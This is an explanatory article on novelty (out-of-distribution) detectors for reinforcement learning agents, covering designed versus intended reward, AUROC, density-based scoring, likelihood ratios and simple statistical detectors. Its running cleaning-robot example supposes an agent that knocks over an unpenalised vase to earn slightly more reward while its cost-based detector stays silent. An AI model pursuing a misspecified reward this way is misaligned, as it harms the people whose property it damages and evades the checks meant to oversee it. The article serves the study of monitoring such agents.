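# Which Representation to Use When Detecting Changes That Matter to an Agent's Reward

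## What a novelty detector does and which changes matter

A novelty detector is a program that compares an artificial agent's situation with those its makers prepared it for, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Engineers add these detectors to robots, vehicles and other systems that act without constant supervision, so that the systems can switch to a safer behavior. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road. Researchers mostly call the task out-of-distribution detection, because the detector looks for inputs that the process that generated the training data would rarely or never produce.

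No two situations are exactly alike, so a detector that reacted to every difference would always raise an alarm. Someone has to decide which differences should trigger one. For an agent that pursues a reward, the obvious candidates are the differences that change how good its behaviour is. But "good" can mean two things here, and the two meanings lead to different judgments in just the situations where people want a detector.

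### The designed reward and the intended reward

A reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. People write the reward function by hand or fit it to human feedback (*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, 2026). The result is the designed reward, which captures only part of the intended reward, what those people actually wanted.

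*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents toy worlds that each have a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a performance function R*, which it does not. In one world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point per step. R* also subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves a box stuck against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner. The researchers could write down R* because they had made the world, but they point out that in real applications neither the agent nor its designer has access to the performance function.

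Designers leave things out of a reward function because there are too many to list. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands on the quickest route, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets, the walls and anything else in the room. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) likewise concludes that designers cannot feasibly anticipate and encode every such effect in advance.

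Such an omission can stay hidden for a long time. Designers check a reward by looking at the behaviour it produces in the situations they have at hand. If none of those contains a vase, a reward with a vase penalty and a reward without one lead to the same behaviour, so the check cannot show which of them the designer should have written. A designed reward is therefore reliable mainly in situations like those it was made for, which is why *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence about the intended reward rather than as its definition. Rewards fitted to human feedback may also give arbitrary values to states that their training data did not cover, as *GIFT* (2026) notes of robots.

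Amodei and colleagues warn that learned systems in unfamiliar conditions tend to be confident as well as wrong, so one can't rely on the system itself to show signs of trouble. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. On average, the network assigned a probability of 91% to the digit it predicted.

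### A cleaning robot and four changes

Amodei and colleagues also introduced an office-cleaning robot, which serves as a running example here. Suppose its designers award one point for each gram of dirt it removes and subtract a little for each minute it takes. They train it in offices with white walls, bright light, at most 50 grams of dirt per room, and nothing breakable on the floor. The robot then encounters four changes: green walls, dimmer lamps, a room with two kilograms of dirt on the floor, and another room with a vase on the robot's route.

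| Change | Does it alter the designed reward of what the robot does? | Does it alter the intended reward? | Should the detector raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted walls | No | No | No |
| Dimmer light | No | No | No |
| More dirt than ever before | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vase on the route | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

The paint and the lamps are nuisance shifts: they change what the robot observes and leave the intended reward as it was. The dirt and the vase are reward-relevant shifts, which change the intended reward of what the robot does. They differ in one respect that matters a great deal later on. Dirt is a feature that the designed reward mentions, here at an unusual value. The vase is an unmentioned feature: it matters to the designers and plays no part in the function they wrote. ("Hardly" rather than "no", because a detour around the vase would cost the robot a few seconds.)

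Two rows need qualification. Dim light is harmless only while the camera can still pick out dirt and obstacles. In near darkness the robot would miss much of the dirt, and the change would become reward-relevant. The heavy dirt is debatable too. The designers chose one point per gram with 50 grams in mind and never considered whether that rate still expresses their wishes at forty times the amount. Two kilograms of soil may well have come out of a plant pot, and somebody may want to keep it. One could also argue that the robot simply has more to clean and needs no supervision for it.

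### From an observation to an alarm

Nearly every detector works in three steps. A representation, or feature map, turns the observation x into a list of numbers φ(x). A scoring rule then turns this list into a single novelty score s, which measures how much the input differs from the training data. A simple score is the distance between φ(x) and the average φ(x) over the training data. Finally, the detector raises an alarm if s exceeds a threshold τ.

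The threshold usually comes from clean data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a collection of tests for such detectors, sets most of its thresholds at a high percentile of the scores from ordinary operation. At the 99th percentile, one ordinary observation in a hundred sets off a false alarm, so a robot that takes ten observations a second would raise one about every ten seconds.

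A false alarm is an alarm raised for a nuisance shift or for no shift at all, and a miss is a failure to raise an alarm for a reward-relevant shift. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Most of the literature defines these errors differently. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions, under which a false positive is an alarm for an input from the training distribution and a false negative is a failure to raise an alarm for an input from any other distribution. Under these definitions, an alarm for green walls counts as correct, even though green walls are a nuisance shift.

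Researchers can compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of positive cases the detector flags against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

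Suppose a detector scores nine rooms. Three ordinary rooms score 1, 2 and 3. Three with nuisance changes, such as new paint or dim lamps, score 5, 7 and 9. Three with reward-relevant changes, such as heavy dirt or a vase, score 4, 6 and 8. If all changed rooms are positives and ordinary rooms are negatives, the changed room scores higher in all 6 × 3 = 18 pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If instead the reward-relevant rooms are positives and the nuisance rooms are negatives, the reward-relevant room scores higher in only three of the 3 × 3 = 9 pairs (6 against 5, and 8 against 5 and 7). The AUROC is then 3/9, or 0.33, which is below the 0.5 expected from random scores. Changing the threshold does not fix this. At 3.5, the detector catches all three reward-relevant rooms but raises three false alarms. At 7.5, it misses two of the reward-relevant rooms and still raises one false alarm, for the room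 that scored 9.

So an AUROC means little until one knows which cases count as positive and which as negative. It also depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on noise, yet confidence separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because its confidence on real digits was mostly even higher. Nor does AUROC depend on how rare the positives are, a limitation that Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. If one room in a thousand contains a reward-relevant change, a detector that catches 90% of these changes and wrongly flags 5% of the other rooms could have an excellent AUROC and still raise about fifty false alarms for every real change.

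### Relevant to which reward?

Much of the research on detectors for agents defines novelty without reference to reward. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies, which change the agent's observations, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment responds to its actions. An anomaly's category does not determine whether it matters to the agent's reward. For example, Nasvytis and colleagues class altered gravity as a semantic anomaly. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, altered gravity in CartPole, a simulation in which an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it. A near-optimal agent that still assumed the original gravity balanced the pole just as well over a wide range of gravity values, but a steady sideways force on the cart lowered its performance.

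Boult and colleagues therefore separate dissimilarity, which measures how far a situation lies from past experience, from regret, which measures how much worse the agent does than the best possible agent would. Paint in the cleaning robot's office adds dissimilarity but no regret. However, only an oracle, an observer with access to the true state of the world, can compute regret in the world itself.

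Benchmarks tend to measure how well a detector finds dissimilarity. Mittag and colleagues injected nine kinds of fault into the flights of a simulated lunar lander and labelled every time step after the start of a fault as anomalous. Five of the nine faults altered only the recording of a completed flight, so they had no effect on how the lander flew or scored. On four of these five, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.997 or more. A faulty sensor could ruin a live flight and is worth detecting, but the labels would have been the same for a harmless fault.

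Paplhám and colleagues show that this is a property of the task and not a flaw in one benchmark. The highest possible AUROC for separating new inputs from training inputs comes from scoring each input x by the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), its probability density under the new conditions divided by its density in training. Neither density depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a detector could be perfect by this measure and still rank green walls above a vase. The researchers also ranked fourteen methods on photographs that had each been labelled by about fifty people, once by how well the methods spotted images from other collections and once by how well they found the images on which the classifier made avoidable errors. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for fairly similar new images and 0.04 for very different ones. On photographs of faces it reached 0.64 and 0.47, so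 methods that are good at one task are sometimes good at the other, but not reliably.

A natural remedy is to define novelty by its effect on reward. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* that if a drone's policy is insensitive to colour and lighting, its detector should be too. They count new conditions as novel only if the robot's average cost (reward with the sign reversed) is higher there than in training. Their detector computes an upper bound on the training cost and raises an alarm when the costs observed as the robot acts exceed that bound by more than chance can plausibly explain. In one test, a robot arm trained to grasp mugs received a cost of 0 for each successful lift and 1 for each failure. When the researchers gave it bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four attempts in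 simulation and three on the real arm. In a simulated drone task, two standard detectors that use the network's output scores also reacted to irrelevant changes, unlike this one.

It is a real improvement, but the cost in question is the designed one. Put such a detector on the cleaning robot and it will rightly ignore the paint and the lamps. The two kilograms of dirt may well escape it, because they raise the robot's reward and the definition counts only changes for the worse. Then the robot reaches the vase, knocks it over, saves a few seconds and earns slightly more than usual. Nothing in the record of costs looks wrong. (An alarm at that stage would come too late for the vase in any case, since the method needs the robot to act first.)

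A detector should therefore track relevance to the intended reward, which is a separate property from relevance to the designed reward, but only the latter is available for training it. In the table's column for the designed reward, the vase is almost indistinguishable from the repainted walls, so a detector that learns what matters from that column alone has no basis for treating them differently. The information that separates them has to come from the raw images, general knowledge about objects, or a person who checks the alarm. The person is the most dependable of these, but can judge the vase only if the detector reacts to it, and will soon stop checking if the detector reacts to every lamp.

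Whether a novelty detector reacts to a change depends largely on where it measures novelty, and there are four main options. It can score the raw observations, such as camera pixels. It can score general-purpose features, which a network has learned from a broad task such as recognising objects in photographs. It can score reward-trained features, which a network has learned by predicting the designed reward, the total of future rewards, or people's preferences. Or it can give the input to several separately trained reward models, networks that learn from human judgements to predict how good a behaviour is, and use the spread of their outputs as the novelty score.

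## Why the same input can be novel in one representation and ordinary in another

Many detectors treat an input x as novel if its probability density is low. Density here is roughly the share of training inputs that fall in a small region around x, divided by the size of that region. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) points out that even distance-based scores often act as stand-ins for density, because a point far from its neighbours tends to lie where density is low. Changing the representation can change the size of the region without changing the share of training inputs in it. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that such a change can completely reverse a detector's judgments.

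### One distribution in three coordinates

Suppose the cleaning robot records a room's brightness as a number x between 0 and 1, and brightness in training had the density p(x) = 2x, so bright rooms were common. A dim room at x = 0.1 has a density of 0.2, and a bright room at x = 0.9 has one of 1.8. A detector that flags low-density inputs would flag the dim room first.

Now give the robot a camera that records x² instead. The rooms are the same, and every reading still corresponds to exactly one brightness, so the robot has lost no information. The densities change all the same. If f is the invertible function that turns the old coordinate into the new one, the change-of-variables formula gives the new density:

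p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

The slope f′(x) measures how much f stretches the line near x. Stretching spreads the same inputs over more space and lowers the density, while squeezing raises it. (In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces the slope and measures the change in volume.) For x², the slope is 2x, so the original density of 2x becomes 2x/2x = 1 everywhere. For a camera that records x⁴, the slope is 4x³ and the density becomes 2x/4x³ = 1/(2x²).

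| Coordinate | Density of the dim room | Density of the bright room | Which room looks more novel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | The dim one |
| x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | The bright one |

In every coordinate, 0.4% of the training rooms have a brightness between 0.09 and 0.11, and 3.6% have one between 0.89 and 0.91. But x⁴ narrows the first interval to a width of about 0.00008 and widens the second to about 0.058, so dividing each probability by its interval's width now gives the first interval the higher density.

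### Le Lan and Dinh's argument

Le Lan and Dinh treat an observation as one record of an underlying situation. The same room could reach the robot as a bitmap, a compressed file or a list of features. In classification, the correct label should not depend on the format. If a classifier c labels every x correctly and f is an invertible recoding, then a classifier that undoes f and applies c labels every f(x) correctly. Le Lan and Dinh hold anomaly detection to the same standard. Their invariance principle requires a detector to give the same results under any continuous invertible change of representation, provided it has unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit the data exactly.

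A density threshold violates this principle, as the two rooms show. The rest of the argument establishes how badly.

For almost any distribution, some invertible map makes the density uniform. In one dimension, this map is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of training inputs below x. For the robot's rooms, this function is x², which explains the middle row of the table. In several dimensions, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement replaces each coordinate in turn with its cumulative distribution given the coordinates before it. Every input then has a density of 1, so a density-based detector can't rank any input as more novel than another.

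A similar construction can produce any ranking. Given a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, it leaves every coordinate except the last unchanged and stretches the last at the rate p(x)/s(x). By the formula, the new density is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). The choice s(x) = 1/(2x²) gives the x⁴ camera. One could also assign a density of 0.1 to a group of ordinary inputs and 1 to everything else, and a detector with a perfect density model would flag the ordinary group.

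Many methods train a network so that its features follow a standard bell curve, but fixing the distribution of the features in advance does not prevent this either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps an inlier with an outlier but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. They first make the density uniform, then rotate the points around the midpoint between the two inputs. The rotation is half a turn at the inputs' distance from the midpoint and decreases to zero further out. Rotating an evenly filled disc leaves it evenly filled, so undoing the first step restores the original distribution with the two inputs exchanged.

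Cameras and image processing apply transformations that engineers do not fully understand, so a robot's features may be scrambled in this way without anyone intending it. Even ordinary colour values can mislead. In one demonstration, Le Lan and Dinh generated an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all were shades of black, about one in a thousand was white, and about one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey that looks almost black. A person would call the white pixels anomalous. But the blacks cover a range of colour values a thousand times as large as the whites do, so black and white have about the same density, 0.001, while the grey has a density of 0.0001. A detector using the true density would therefore flag only the grey pixels.

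So even a perfect density model does not determine which inputs are anomalous. Researchers have found that image density models often assign higher density to images from other datasets than to their training images, and better training would not be enough to fix this in general. Le Lan and Dinh note that the problem persists even when a representation contains only task-relevant information, so choosing better features would not be enough either. A designer who keeps only the grams of dirt still has to decide whether to record grams, their square or their logarithm.

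### Saying in advance where anomalies lie

Their remedy is to state the missing assumption. A detector can use the ratio p(x)/b(x) instead of the density p(x), where the background density b(x) is a guess about how anomalies are distributed. A change of coordinate divides both densities by the same slope, so the ratio stays the same. Suppose anomalous rooms are equally likely to have any brightness x. Then b(x) = 1, and the ratios for the dim and bright rooms are 0.2 and 1.8. In the x⁴ coordinate, the background densities become 250 and 0.343, and the ratios are still 50/250 = 0.2 and 0.617/0.343 = 1.8.

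A plain density threshold implicitly relies on such a guess too. Järve and colleagues prove that thresholding the density gives the best possible AUROC if anomalies are uniform in the chosen space. For the x⁴ camera, uniform anomalies would mean that about 94% of anomalous rooms have a brightness above 0.5. The paper also conjectures that some change of space can always make the anomalies uniform. This is true under mild conditions, but the map is built from the anomalies' own cumulative distribution, so one would have to know where the anomalies are before choosing the space to search.

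A novelty detector has to rely on some assumption about which changes will occur. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that every test on single inputs does no better than chance against some alternative distributions, even if it uses the exact training distribution. In one of the paper's examples, the training data form a round bell curve in the plane, so the density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre. If every point is moved onto a diagonal line without changing that distance, its density under the training distribution stays the same, so a detector that uses only this density cannot distinguish the moved points from the training data.

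### Objections to the invariance principle

Reviewers for the machine learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle, according to *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection* (Abu Zaid, 2022), an article for appliedAI. Abu Zaid agrees with them and gives an example. Some scientists know that a particle's state is spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where the density is half as high, and they want to find that interval. Their instrument can only compare two particles, so for each particle they record the share of other particles with a lower state. That share is the cumulative distribution function at the particle's state, so the recorded values are uniform wherever the interval lies, and no analysis of them can locate it.

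A detector that satisfied the principle would have to give the same answer for the true states as for these useless records, so it would fail even with good data. Abu Zaid shows that in one dimension such a detector reduces to a list of percentiles chosen before anyone sees the data. For instance, it might always flag the dimmest 1% of rooms, whatever the distribution of brightness.

Shell Nº5's *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* (2020), a blog post on an earlier version of the paper, also finds the principle too restrictive and suggests a weaker one, that a detector should ignore only changes its designers know to be irrelevant, such as the rotation of a whole system of particles. For the cleaning robot, this might mean giving a room and its mirror image the same score.

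These objections defeat the principle, at least as a general requirement, but do not affect the calculations. Abu Zaid agrees that density scoring needs justification, and says it would be justified if anomalies were rare, overlapped little with normal data, and were not concentrated in one place. The last assumption is doubtful for a robot that encounters the same vase every evening.

Zhang and colleagues dispute whether the problem arises for real images at all. If the training distribution could never produce the anomalies, a perfect model gives them a density of zero in every coordinate system. They attribute the failures of image models to errors in estimating the density. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, likewise assume that normal and anomalous data do not overlap, since detection would otherwise be ill-posed.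 Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the two kinds of data overlap.

Zhang and colleagues may well be right about photographs of animals and of house numbers, but the dispute matters less for an agent. If no training office had green walls or a vase, a perfect model would assign zero density to offices with either one. The detector would then flag both changes with equal confidence, which does not help the person checking the alarms tell which one matters.

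### Features that merge different inputs

The maps so far have all been invertible, but most useful representations lose information, and this can be a benefit. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that tracks the frequency of each breed would typically rate a dog as 100 times more novel than a cat. This rating is useless for detecting animals other than dogs and cats, and merging the breeds into "dog" and "cat" removes the problem.

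The drawback of merging inputs is that no detector built on the representation can tell them apart. If two inputs a and b have the same features, φ(a) = φ(b), then s(φ(a)) = s(φ(b)) for every scoring rule s. More data, a better density model, or the right background distribution cannot change this. For example, if the robot's representation contains only the grams of dirt in a room, every detector built on it gives the same score to a room with a vase and an equally dirty room without one.

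A novel input is almost as hard to detect when its features are nearly the same as a familiar input's as when they are identical. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, and the network mapped both to largely the same region, which researchers call feature collapse. A standard distance score on these features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

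### Features that drown out the change

Keeping everything can also make a change harder to detect. Suppose a representation has d independent dimensions, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and the novelty score is the squared distance from the training average. In ordinary operation, the score has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). If a vase shifts one dimension by 5 standard deviations, the score rises by 5² = 25 on average.

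With d = 10, the score's standard deviation across ordinary rooms is about 4.5, so the vase moves the score by 5.6 standard deviations and stands out. With d = 10,000, the standard deviation is about 141, so the vase moves the score by 0.18 standard deviations. A detector with its threshold at the 99th percentile of ordinary scores would then flag about 1.6% of rooms with a vase, compared with 1% of ordinary rooms. If it used only the dimension that the vase changes, it would flag about 99% of rooms with a vase.

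Small changes across every dimension have the opposite effect. If dimmer lamps shift each of the 10,000 dimensions by just 0.2 standard deviations, they add 10,000 × 0.04 = 400 to the score, or 2.8 standard deviations, and the same detector flags more than two-thirds of the dim rooms. The lamps score far higher than the vase, although no single dimension changed noticeably.

Real features are neither independent nor bell-shaped, so these figures are only a guide, but experiments show the same effect. Li and colleagues measured novelty in four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the features to even out their spread. Keeping only the directions most useful for spotting the new images raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, they found those directions using the new images, which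 a designer would not have in advance. Directions chosen for one collection of new images also made detection worse on others.

### How much a representation may discard

A representation should therefore discard as much as possible without merging situations that differ in what people want. One can state this requirement precisely. Let r(x) be the reward for what the agent does in situation x, and let F be a set of plausible intended rewards, the functions that the designers might, for all anyone knows, actually want. A representation φ suffices for F if any two inputs with the same features get the same reward under every member of F:

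if φ(a) = φ(b), then r(a) = r(b) for every r in F.

If φ is insufficient, at least two situations differ under some plausible reward, but no detector built on φ can distinguish them.

How much φ can discard depends on the size of F. If F contains only the designed reward, φ can keep just that reward, a single number. The cleaning robot could discard everything about a room except the points it earns there. If F gains a second reward that also penalises broken vases, φ has to register vases wherever they affect that penalty, but it can still ignore the paint. If F contains every possible function, φ must be the raw observation or an invertible recoding of it, because for any two different inputs, some function gives them different values.

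Li and colleagues reach a similar view without mentioning reward. They recommend a coarse-grained representation that captures the attributes needed to separate new inputs from familiar ones and ideally nothing more. They add that the right choice depends on what the user means by "new".

A sufficient representation is guaranteed only to keep the relevant difference somewhere in its features. That difference need not be large or have low density, so a vase can still get an ordinary score. This is more likely with a larger F, because φ must then keep more dimensions.

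Choosing F is hard because a designer who forgot the vase when writing the reward will probably forget it again when listing alternatives. It is safer to define F by kind, for example as every function that depends only on which objects are in the room and where they are. A representation that suffices for this set must include the vase even if nobody thought of it, and it can drop the colour of the walls. But it would also drop whether the paint is wet, which the designers would want to know before the robot brushed against it.

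## Measuring novelty in raw observations

A raw-space detector scores camera images or sensor readings as they arrive, so it doesn't discard information that might matter to the reward. It needs no labels, no reward and no list of plausible rewards, and it doesn't depend on the robot's task. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) count this independence from the task as an advantage in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, because the rejection criteria of a detector built on a particular classifier reflect that classifier's peculiarities.

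### From an observation to a score

A density model estimates the log-density, log p(x), of an observation x, and the novelty score is −log p(x). For images, researchers have used normalizing flows such as Glow, which turn an image into Gaussian noise through a series of invertible steps, and autoregressive models such as PixelCNN, which predict each pixel from the pixels before it.

An autoencoder also takes in one observation, x. One network, f, compresses x into a short list of numbers, and another network, g, rebuilds the observation from that list. The score is the squared error of the rebuilt observation, ‖x − g(f(x))‖². Engineers train both networks only on ordinary observations and hope the networks will rebuild any others badly.

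Prediction-error detectors take in the current observation s_t, the agent's action a_t and the next observation s_{t+1}. A standard one is PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. In the version that Mittag and colleagues include in OOD-RL-Bench, several networks each draw several guesses ŝ at the next observation, and the score is the squared distance from the true one to the closest guess:

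z_t = min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ‖²

Trajectory statistics summarise a run of recent observations, for instance by averaging each sensor's readings. The oldest method of this kind is the cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It tracks a quantity e_t whose normal average is ν and at each step updates a running total, g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k), where k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. A deviation too slight to stand out at any one moment accumulates until the total crosses the threshold.

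### Image models that preferred other datasets

Christopher Bishop proposed density models for novelty detection in 1994, and researchers were still recommending them in 2017. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the density model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used it to score photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They reported results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of colour values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference totals about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave a typical house number roughly 2^3300 times the density of a typical animal or vehicle.

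PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder behaved the same way, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to animals and vehicles, so the effect runs in only one direction. Images of a single colour received the highest density, at 0.59 bits.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to the colour values of the house numbers, which have about the same averages as those of CIFAR-10 but vary less. A bell curve fitted to the training data is highest in the middle, so inputs that cluster there get a higher density than the training data. In one dimension, if the training data have variance σ² and the new data have the same mean and a smaller variance τ², the average log-density of the new data is higher by (σ² − τ²)/(2σ²). The full derivation is only a local approximation and covers a restricted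 version of Glow, but it correctly predicted that moving all pixel values towards mid-grey would raise the density of a set of images.

How a novelty score responds to degraded images matters for a robot with a dirty lens or weak lamps. Viviers and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and scored corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs at five strengths. With random noise, the AUROC was 1.00 even at the mildest strength. Brightness changes gave 0.58 to 0.74. With reduced contrast, the AUROC fell from 0.39 at the mildest strength to 0.02 at the strongest, so the model ranked nearly every badly washed-out photograph as more ordinary than the untouched ones.

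Their remedy flags log-densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low, and adds a similar measure based on the gradient of the log-density. It raised the AUROC for the strongest loss of contrast from 0.02 to 0.91. This is clear progress for finding faulty cameras, but it may mean more false alarms for people who want to hear only about changes that matter to the robot's work.

### Dividing out the background

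The log-density of an autoregressive model is a sum with one term per pixel, so a wall that fills 60% of the picture supplies 60% of the terms. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu et al., 2019) measured the consequences on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing on a black background. A picture's log-density had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Handwritten digits leave even more of the picture black, and a model trained on clothing usually assigned them a higher density than clothing, so detecting digits by their low density gave an AUROC of 0.089. The paper found a similar effect in DNA, where the density of a bacterial sequence depended heavily on how many of its letters were G or C.

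Their correction assumes that an input consists of a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S that are independent of each other, so that p(x) = p(x_B)p(x_S). They train one model p_θ on the ordinary data. They then replace a random share of the pixels or letters, usually 10% to 20%, and train a second model p_θ0 on the result. The replacements break up shirts and digits but mostly preserve broad statistics such as the amount of black. If both models fit the background equally well, it cancels from the ratio:

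LLR(x) = log [p_θ(x) / p_θ0(x)] ≈ log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ0(x_S)

A low ratio now marks an input as novel. The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits against clothing and from 0.095 to 0.931 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. For newly discovered bacteria against known ones, it rose only from 0.626 to 0.755. The second model also serves as the background density b(x) from Le Lan and Dinh's remedy, so the ratio no longer depends on the choice of coordinates.

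Ren and colleagues tuned the replacement rate on a different kind of novel data, such as pictures of letters when the test was on digits, although they report that simulated novel data can serve too. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) objects to this tuning and to the condition that both models must fit the background equally well. It instead subtracts the length of the compressed image file from the novelty score, since images that compress well tend to get high densities. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) later found that methods which train a network on perturbed inputs fail for certain datasets. Work on such corrections continues, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still starts from the unreliability of plain likelihood.

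Black pixels were common in the training data of both models, and the ratio removes the effect of how much of this familiar background a picture contains. The cleaning robot's green walls, however, are an unfamiliar background. The second model trained on pictures with random colours scattered through them, so it may well give green a higher density than the first model does. The ratio would then fall, and the detector would raise an alarm for the paint.

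Improving the density model does not solve the problem either, because a more accurate model can be worse at detecting new data. Li and colleagues give an example in which the training data follow a bell curve around 0 and the new data follow an equally wide one around 2. Scoring novelty with the true training density separates them with an AUROC of about 0.86, because values far below 0 also score as novel. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives larger values higher novelty scores and reaches 0.92, the best possible result. With real image features, the researchers' density model also detected new images better when they deliberately made it fit the training data worse.

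### Strange inputs that are easy to rebuild or predict

Reconstruction error detects novelty only if the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar inputs poorly, and often it reconstructs them well. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies that lie far from all normal data. For example, suppose two sensors on the cleaning robot, one for the weight of its dust bin and one for the load on its motor, always rise together. A linear autoencoder that compresses each pair of readings to one number learns the line on which the pairs lie. It then reconstructs any point on that line without error, even one forty times further out than anything in training, which two kilograms of dirt could produce. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) notes that the conditions under which autoencoders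 are reliable remain poorly understood.

Prediction error misses a different kind of novelty. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can be in unfamiliar territory where every step is still predictable. For example, a vase on the floor stands still and looks much like any other solid object from one frame to the next, until the robot hits it. Prediction error can also be large in familiar situations where the next observation is hard to predict, such as when ordinary dust swirls in front of the camera.

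To cover the blind spot, the researchers added a score for unusual combinations of observation and action to their prediction-based detector. It brought no discernible benefit in their six simulated environments, but the anomalies there were corrupted observations, faulty actions and altered dynamics, not stationary new objects. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps helped most, adding 0.040 to the AUROC at medium severity. Including the agent's action in the model's input added 0.010.

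### DEEDEE and the power of simple statistics

If raw scores mostly reflect broad statistics, one might as well compute those statistics directly. Nasvytis and colleagues had already built DEXTER, a detector that extracts 794 features from every ten-step window of every sensor. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cut the 794 features to two.

Their summary describes the two as an episode-wise mean and a kernel similarity to a summary of the training data. The algorithm they set out works on shorter stretches. For each sensor, it takes the mean of the last ten readings and a similarity between the newest reading and the others:

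k = s · exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences, and s and σ set the scale. The similarity is high while a sensor's reading holds steady and drops when the reading jumps. The method uses the training data to build an isolation forest for each sensor. The forest makes random cuts through the training values and gives a high score to any point that a few cuts can separate from the rest. The final score is the average over all sensors.

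DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM, so the advertised 600-fold saving is roughly its saving over DEXTER. Accuracy depended on the type of anomaly. With time-correlated noise in the observations, DEEDEE's AUROC averaged 0.86 and DEXTER's 0.81. With the noise in the state of the simulated world instead, the averages were 0.79 and 0.70. With changes such as a heavier body or a constant outside force, DEEDEE usually matched or trailed DEXTER. In Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, PEDM detected four of the five severe changes with an AUROC of at least 0.95, while DEEDEE stayed between 0.65 and 0.72.

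None of these shifts was designed to be harmless. The tests define light, medium and strong correlated noise as noise that reduces the agent's total reward by 1%, 25% and 50%. Light noise is therefore the closest thing to a nuisance shift in the tests. With the simplest noise on Reacher's observations, DEEDEE reached an AUROC of 0.83 when the noise reduced reward by 1% and 0.82 when it reduced reward by half, while DEXTER went from 0.67 to 0.97. DEEDEE's figures would please an engineer who wants early warning of a failing sensor, but they suggest that its score is a poor guide to how much a change matters.

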